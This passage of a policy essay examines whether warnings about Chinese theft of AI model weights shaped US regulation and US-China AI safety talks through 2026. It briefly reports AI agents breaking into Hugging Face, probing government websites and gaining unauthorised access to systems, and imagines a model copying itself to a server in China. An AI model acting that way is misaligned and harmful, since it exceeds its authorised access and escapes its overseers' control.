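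American companies were citing China to argue against regulation long before safety groups began campaigning about stolen models. Transformer reports that in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make Americans fall behind Chinese competitors. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, describes companies and national security figures using the same argument against competition and privacy rules.

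In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, warned on a website that it would help China take the lead. A year later the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran Facebook and television adverts about the race with China. Its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead".

It is hard to tell how much difference this made. Governor Newsom gave other reasons for vetoing SB 1047, and he signed SB 53 a year later, when talk of a race was at least as common. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a much larger bill. The ban's supporters warned that America would lose the AI race to China without it, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, an article by the law professor Gilad Abiri. The ban did not become law, but it would probably have blocked SB 53, including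 the requirement to describe how a company protects its weights.

Abiri also quotes a speech in which Vice President JD Vance warned about AI theft but still argued against regulation. Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that some authoritarian regimes had "stolen and used AI" to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. He also warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry".

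The companies' submissions on Trump's AI plan a month later contained similar combinations. OpenAI wrote that state regulation might undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic wanted the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but also wanted more capacity to test powerful systems. OpenAI's proposal should worry supporters of a security mandate most, because a company can agree that Chinese spies are dangerous, accept the government's help against them, and present this cooperation as a reason against binding rules.

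Abiri calls the belief that a country must give up oversight to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it makes sense only if three things are true:

- The speed gained by deregulating produces a lasting lead.
- Safety rules slow developers down enough to matter.
- Getting ahead does more for national security than the lack of oversight does to harm it.

He disputes all three. Against the first, he cites a website where users compare chatbots' answers, on which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Users' preferences are a poor guide to which model is better at hacking or research, but they suggest the lead was short-lived. The China-theft argument could weaken this reasoning, because if advocates succeeded in securing the weights, the American lead might last longer, and giving up safety rules to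 extend it would look more worthwhile.

Abiri sees a similar pattern in China. In July 2023 Beijing dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, though it kept its security assessments and strict rules on content. He admits that the evidence about China's motives is circumstantial, because its officials make policy in private.

### Did safety groups help to lower the standard?

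Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of AI Now put some of the blame on the safety movement. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations use the supposed arms race and the fear of extinction to justify faster military use of AI. They say that this has replaced the strict tests engineers apply to other dangerous systems with vaguer ones that the industry sets for itself.

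They compare this with the early work on nuclear power by Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had helped build the first atomic bombs. Starr proposed that nuclear power should be no more dangerous than the risks people accept in daily life, with an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought experts should measure risks and society should decide which ones to accept, and he kept this view during an arms race with the Soviet Union.

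Their complaint applies to Defense Secretary Hegseth's view that the dangers of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". It is less convincing as an objection to weight security, because a rule that forces a developer to protect its weights raises a standard, whatever argument persuaded Congress to pass it. The complaint would, however, apply to an advocate who won such a rule by telling the Pentagon that it had to adopt AI faster than China.

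### Safety rules may cost very little time

The industry's argument that safety rules help China depends on how much the rules slow American companies. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate the slowdown from California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar federal proposal.

He guessed from the budgets of two nonprofits that test models that testing for dangerous abilities, as such laws expect, would cost a developer about $25 million. He expected the next generation of models to cost at least $25 billion to train, so the tests would add about 0.1% to the cost. People at AI companies told him that delays and complexity would raise the figure to about 1%. He allowed another 1% for the measures he expected safety groups to ask for next, such as outside audits and tracking the location of chips.

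Alexander put the American advantage in computing power at about ten to one, which he thought amounted to a lead of one or two years. An extra 2% in costs would reduce the advantage to about 9.8 to one. If time and computing power are related as he assumes, America would lose only three to six days of its lead.

His estimate is rough, and it doesn't cover the strictest weight security, which SB 53 does not require. In the earlier example, security that slowed research by 10% shortened the lead by more than a month every year. Opponents could therefore reasonably object that SL5 would help China, but they would have a poor case against publishing a safety plan.

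### The pauses of 2026

American developers paused some training in the summer and autumn of 2026, so rivalry with China did not make caution impossible. Axios reported that OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of that month that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September, after disclosing that its agents had probed American government websites.

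Two weeks is about an eighth of a four-month lead. OpenAI stopped only part of its work, so it probably lost less than that, but the delay may still have been longer than Alexander thinks the safety laws would cause. The company was responding to what its own systems had done. However, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had stopped for good, and we can't tell from the pauses how much longer they would have lasted without competitors.

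Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported him. This was a marked change for Amodei, who had told Congress in 2023 that a pause in American development would only hand power "to adversaries who do not share our values".

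Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests why such a change might happen. Each company does best by racing when the risk of disaster is low, but racing no longer makes sense when the risk is high, even for a company that cares only about profit. At intermediate levels of risk, both outcomes are possible, and a company will go slowly only if it expects its rival to do the same. A warning that the rival will never slow down could do the most harm in this middle range. Evidence that the technology is dangerous, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, would push the companies towards caution.

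The government was less receptive. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his promise that the United States would stay ahead of China.

### How much do advocates add?

Safety advocates did not invent the idea of an AI race with China. Transformer dates American fears to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which had contracts with the Defense Department, bought a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". This was six weeks before Americans for Responsible Innovation held its online panel on model piracy. Other technology executives had given Trump's inauguration fund $1 million each. A safety group's warning about stolen weights adds little to a message backed by people with that much money and access.

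The government's chip policy is another reason to doubt that such warnings change much. It has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Alexander cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that allowing sales of advanced chips could cut America's advantage in computing power to about two to one. That would shrink the lead far more than any safety law he considered. He points out that some people who cite China when they oppose safety rules, including David Sacks, have supported selling chips to the country. People who invoke China selectively probably have other reasons for opposing the rules, and would keep opposing them even if safety groups never mentioned theft.

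Advocates may have done more to speed up the race by forecasting AGI than by warning about theft. Transformer reports that Biden's officials limited China's access to chips partly because they feared losing a race to AGI, and that one of the people involved, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Oxford. In 2024, after Aschenbrenner published his essays, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. Nobody has shown that the essays caused this. But a forecast that the first country to build AGI will dominate the world is much more likely to start a race than a warning that China might steal a useful product.

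Advocates may also persuade people the industry can't. Lawmakers expect OpenAI to mention China when it wants lighter rules, so they learn little when it does. They have more reason to believe that China is about to catch up if they hear it from someone who wants AI to slow down, because the claim seems to weaken the case for slowing down.

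## Effects on safety talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials can agree on limits for dangerous AI only if they are willing to meet and have scientists who can tell them what to ask for. Warnings about Chinese theft could make both less likely, by making a shared research project look like an opening for spies or by giving a politician's opponents a reason to attack her for meeting Chinese experts. The warnings could also lead Beijing to doubt that Washington cares about safety at all. But an American official may speak more freely about a model's dangers if she is confident that nobody can steal it.

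### Talks before 2025

AI was first a topic at a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). At a summit in Britain that year, both governments also signed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement that mentions the danger of people failing to control the most advanced AI.

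Scientists from the two countries went further in Track II talks, where participants don't speak for their governments. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes a 2023 statement from one series of these talks, the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In it, the participants asked governments to define "red lines" for AI. If a system crossed one, its developer would have to shut it down immediately, "including all copies".

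Like the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, this would work only if nobody had stolen a copy of the model. Wasil and Durgin also found some official concern in China about losing control of AI. A standards committee there had told companies to be cautious with models that can deceive people or replicate themselves.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, two months after American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding with stealing Google's secrets. Bucknall and colleagues report that the two governments planned more meetings. When the researchers discuss what has affected official cooperation on AI, they mention American limits on chip exports but not accusations of theft.

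In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. A month earlier, Biden had made foreign spying on American AI companies a top intelligence priority. There is no public sign that this affected the agreement, but the agreement gave little reason to fear theft, because a leader can promise to keep machines away from the launch decision without revealing a model or a training method. A promise to test new models before release would raise many more questions about the models themselves.

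Concern about theft appeared in American plans for working with other countries. According to a summary quoted by Wasil and Durgin, the Future of AI Innovation Act, a 2024 Senate bill, would have had American agencies develop AI standards with "like-minded" countries. Those countries would have needed adequate research security and protection for intellectual property. China, which American officials accuse of stealing technology, would have been unlikely to qualify, although its politics would probably have excluded it anyway.

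### A complaint in Shanghai

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, a few days before the World AI Conference opened in Shanghai. The plan opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Samm Sacks, a New America fellow who was in Shanghai for the conference, later told Transformer that one Chinese participant had said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

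A Chinese adviser who proposes tests that would delay a new model has to answer colleagues who say that the Americans will use the delay to win. Those colleagues can quote the plan's first line, just as American opponents of regulation cite Chinese ambitions.

Sacks's story is the most direct evidence that American rhetoric has hurt the cause of AI safety in China, but it rests on one person's remark, reported by someone else months later, and the remark concerned dominance, not espionage. An accusation of theft might offend Chinese officials more than a boast about winning, but it doesn't imply that the United States plans to hurry. The story is therefore a stronger argument against promising Congress "victory", as Mark Beall did a month before the conference, than against warning it about spies.

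Nor did the plan end contact between experts. Beall himself went to China with two colleagues the following spring to discuss loss of control.

### The attacks on Bernie Sanders

On 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a public discussion at the Capitol on whether AI threatens human existence. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026), the speakers were Max Tegmark of MIT, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, and two Chinese experts who joined online: Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance. All four thought prominent warnings about extinction were not exaggerated. Xue said that tension between the two countries was one reason international efforts to govern AI remained "fragmented".

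Critics attacked Bernie Sanders's panel with Chinese AI experts before it took place. Fox News' *Bernie Sanders' plans to schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash* quotes Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, who said he respected Sanders's concerns but that Americans shouldn't "partner with foreign adversaries" in discussing them. Representative Pat Harrigan accused Sanders of wanting to give China "a seat at the table" when America decides how to handle AI. According to Transformer, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on X that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. After the panel, *Bernie's Beijing Panel and the Horseshoe AI Doomers*, an article in the partisan newsletter Dossier, called the Chinese speakers "state-aligned figures" and described the fear of extinction as a case for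 "unilateral disarmament".

These critics objected to Chinese influence on American rules and to Sanders's own proposals, which included a ban on building new data centres. None of them claimed that Xue or Zeng, who appeared on a public video call, would steal anything. Harrigan even complained that China was protecting its AI too well. Beijing had just blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, and he accused it of "locking down" its most powerful AI assets.

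The episode shows that an American politician can be attacked for meeting Chinese scientists, but it doesn't show that warnings about theft caused the attacks. The warnings may have contributed to the general distrust that made the attacks easy, but trade disputes, China's political system and years of speeches about an AI race also contributed.

Sanders could withstand the criticism. He told reporters that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). A junior member of Congress who saw the headlines might turn down the next invitation without anyone outside the office knowing, so this kind of damage will tend not to appear in the public record.

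The attacks also depended on who took part in the meetings. Transformer reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side. Bessent was discussing the dangers of AI with a Chinese vice-premier less than five months after he criticised Sanders.

### Suspicion of scientists

A safety agreement would eventually need researchers who trust one another's results, even though politicians can meet without agreeing on anything technical. American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors for Americans, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-authors.

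Bucknall and colleagues describe several risks that such work poses to a government. It might make AI more capable in general, or help a rival more than it helped the government's own side. Scientists might reveal weapons secrets while designing a test of whether a model can help build weapons. A partner might plant a backdoor in software that the two sides wrote together. Universities already tell researchers to check whether a foreign partner has military links or appears on a sanctions list.

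Chinese espionage increases this suspicion even when safety advocates don't mention it. A researcher who has received one of the fake offers of collaboration that Proofpoint traced to Chinese hackers has good reason to hesitate when a real Chinese professor writes to her.

Advocates can make the problem worse by treating every Chinese scientist as a possible agent. Complaints about that kind of suspicion helped end the Justice Department's China Initiative. A narrower warning that explained which hackers were sending false invitations, and how they worked, could help American scientists decide which invitations to accept.

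Whether rivals can cooperate also depends on the subject of the research. Bucknall and colleagues think they could probably work together on shared protocols and on ways to verify that each side is keeping an AI agreement. Tests of whether an AI model can help someone make biological or nuclear weapons are harder to share because the questions themselves can be sensitive.

### Talks in the middle of a dispute about copying

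Accusations of copying did not stop the United States and China from opening a formal dialogue on AI in September 2026. Semafor reported that the United States was threatening Chinese AI companies with sanctions at the time and that Beijing was promising to retaliate.

| 2026 | Accusations, penalties and limits | Steps in the talks |
|---|---|---|
| July | A White House official accuses Moonshot of secretly distilling an Anthropic model | None announced |
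| September | American agencies accuse six Chinese companies of distillation | First official AI dialogue under Trump; he and Xi agree on a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| October | The United States imposes sanctions on Linwei Ding's company and four others | Preparations for a second round |
| November | A House report accuses China of using "stolen intelligence"; Washington tightens limits on chips | Trump and Xi agree to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI; second round planned for 27 November |

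The September dialogue took place during trade talks in the United States. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reports that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. China's commerce ministry announced it on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same ministry rejected the American distillation charges, but the dispute evidently didn't stop it from talking to the United States.

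Trump and Xi then met at the White House. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), they agreed that the dialogue would meet again by November. They also agreed that each government would have a way to alert the other to serious incidents. InfoCom, a Greek technology publication, pointed out that they hadn't made clear which incidents would count or what information they would exchange. China's foreign ministry said it was willing to continue the dialogue and saw it as part of a stable relationship, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The ministry also insisted that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI.

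Some Chinese commentary was more suspicious of American motives. In an editorial on 12 November, the state newspaper China Daily argued that the United States was contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while limiting high-tech exports to China. The newspaper still called for the two countries to put cooperation first. Its example of American bad faith was the export limits, which Beijing would have opposed even if nobody had accused a Chinese company of copying.

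Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, just after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia over his links to an alleged Chinese spy, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports. Bessent said the two presidents didn't discuss the matter, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the official Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

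The silence about Huang may mean that the leaders can keep espionage separate from safety, or that they avoid subjects that might spoil a friendly meeting. If they are avoiding such subjects, the dialogue may struggle with any topic that involves secrets, including most of the important questions about advanced AI.

### What the sequence can prove

The formal talks that began in the autumn of 2026 disprove the strong claim that accusations of copying make such talks impossible. They are much weaker evidence on whether accusations make talks less likely. Suppose an observer initially thinks it equally likely that accusations leave the chance of talks at 60% and that they cut it to 30%. After seeing the talks begin, she should still put the chance that accusations do harm at one in three. She also can't know whether the talks would have started sooner or achieved more without the accusations.

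Both governments had other reasons to meet, any of which could have outweighed the anger over distillation. China wanted to stop Washington from adding more export controls, and an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* called Trump "Xi's best option". A trade truce was due to expire in January 2027. AI agents had also begun breaking into real computer systems, which gave officials a specific danger to discuss. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country would be a likely reason to use the new channel.

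The accusations were also a poor test of the China-theft argument because most were about distillation. An announcement that Chinese intelligence had stolen the weights of a leading American model would be far more serious, and nobody knows whether the dialogue would survive it. The accusers were also mainly government officials and members of Congress, so these events provide almost no evidence about the effect of safety groups.

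Factors other than espionage also limit the talks. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected any global regulation that might restrain AI, Interfax-Ukraine reported. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. According to VOA, he explained that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

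### The case that security helps

Safety advocates who argue for weight security can reply that it would make talks easier. The usual precedent is from the Cold War, when the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. These locks prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Americans would be safer if a rogue Soviet officer couldn't start a war, and according to Bucknall and colleagues, the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons.

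RAND's commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the case to AI. It attributes part of the success with the Soviet Union to earlier contact between the two countries' experts. The United States also had reasons to share the locks with China and Pakistan, but the lack of such contact made this harder. RAND therefore recommends meeting Chinese specialists on AI safety now, even if the meetings achieve little at first, so that the two sides know each other when they need to cooperate.

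RAND also takes a warning from the locks. American officials feared that Pakistan, once it had better control over its weapons, would keep them closer to readiness. Safety methods for AI could similarly help China build stronger systems:

- The technique of training a model on people's ratings of its answers can teach it American values or the Communist Party's.
- A test of a model's hacking ability can also help to train a better hacker.
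- Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would be useful to developers who are short of chips.

RAND proposes that the two countries discuss less technical matters, such as how to manage risks, where to set red lines and how to report incidents. It thinks the United States could learn from China about incident reporting, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it.

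The channel that Trump and Xi agreed on fits this advice well, but another part of the plan, exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release, fits it less well. Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to make this exchange, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the Chinese business publication Caixin, the law professor Gilad Abiri wrote that the talks should turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. Officials could agree that every developer should test for hacking ability without giving each other the tests, but they would have to be careful about how much they shared.

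RAND was arguing only for care over what Americans share, but its reasoning can also support stronger protection of model weights. Discretion at a meeting protects very little if spies can copy the model itself. If the two countries ever agreed not to build models beyond a certain level, each would want to be sure that nobody could steal the most advanced existing model and develop it further. Better security on both sides would make such an agreement easier to trust.

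Guarding model weights doesn't stop people at the talks from revealing sensitive information in conversation. The experts at RAND's workshop on algorithmic secrets worried about this kind of leak. Weight security would reduce the overall harm from China's spying, but not the harm from a careless remark in a meeting.

Fear of theft could also keep officials from using the incident channel when it was most needed. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. If an unreleased American model copied itself to a server in China, a quick warning to Beijing might help to contain it, but would also reveal to Chinese intelligence where to find the weights. An American official who believed that China had been trying to steal the model would be tempted to say nothing. A cap on outgoing data might prevent this dilemma by keeping the model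 from leaving.

Weight security could become a subject for the talks. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) proposes that a subgroup of the official dialogue seek agreement on how to keep advanced AI away from non-state actors. Such work resembles the nuclear locks more than most safety research does. Each country would be safer if terrorists couldn't steal the other's models. Securing a model also doesn't make it more capable, which removes much of RAND's worry about helping a competitor.

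Cooperation on security would still be difficult, because measures that keep terrorists out of a Chinese laboratory would also hinder American spies, and explaining America's best defences could help Chinese spies get past them. The two sides could start with protection against criminals and insiders, since RAND has published 262 controls for that purpose. A larger obstacle is that many leading Chinese developers give their model weights away. Wasil and Durgin quote a 2023 Chinese government initiative that calls for making AI technologies publicly available on open-source terms. Beijing's proposal in October 2026 to ban exports of some hacking tools suggests that it may be willing to make exceptions.

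American advocates who have spent years accusing China of theft may find it awkward to propose that China help prevent it. The Cold War suggests that this need not rule out cooperation. Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, yet less than 20 years after the project ended, the United States explained the locks on its nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union.
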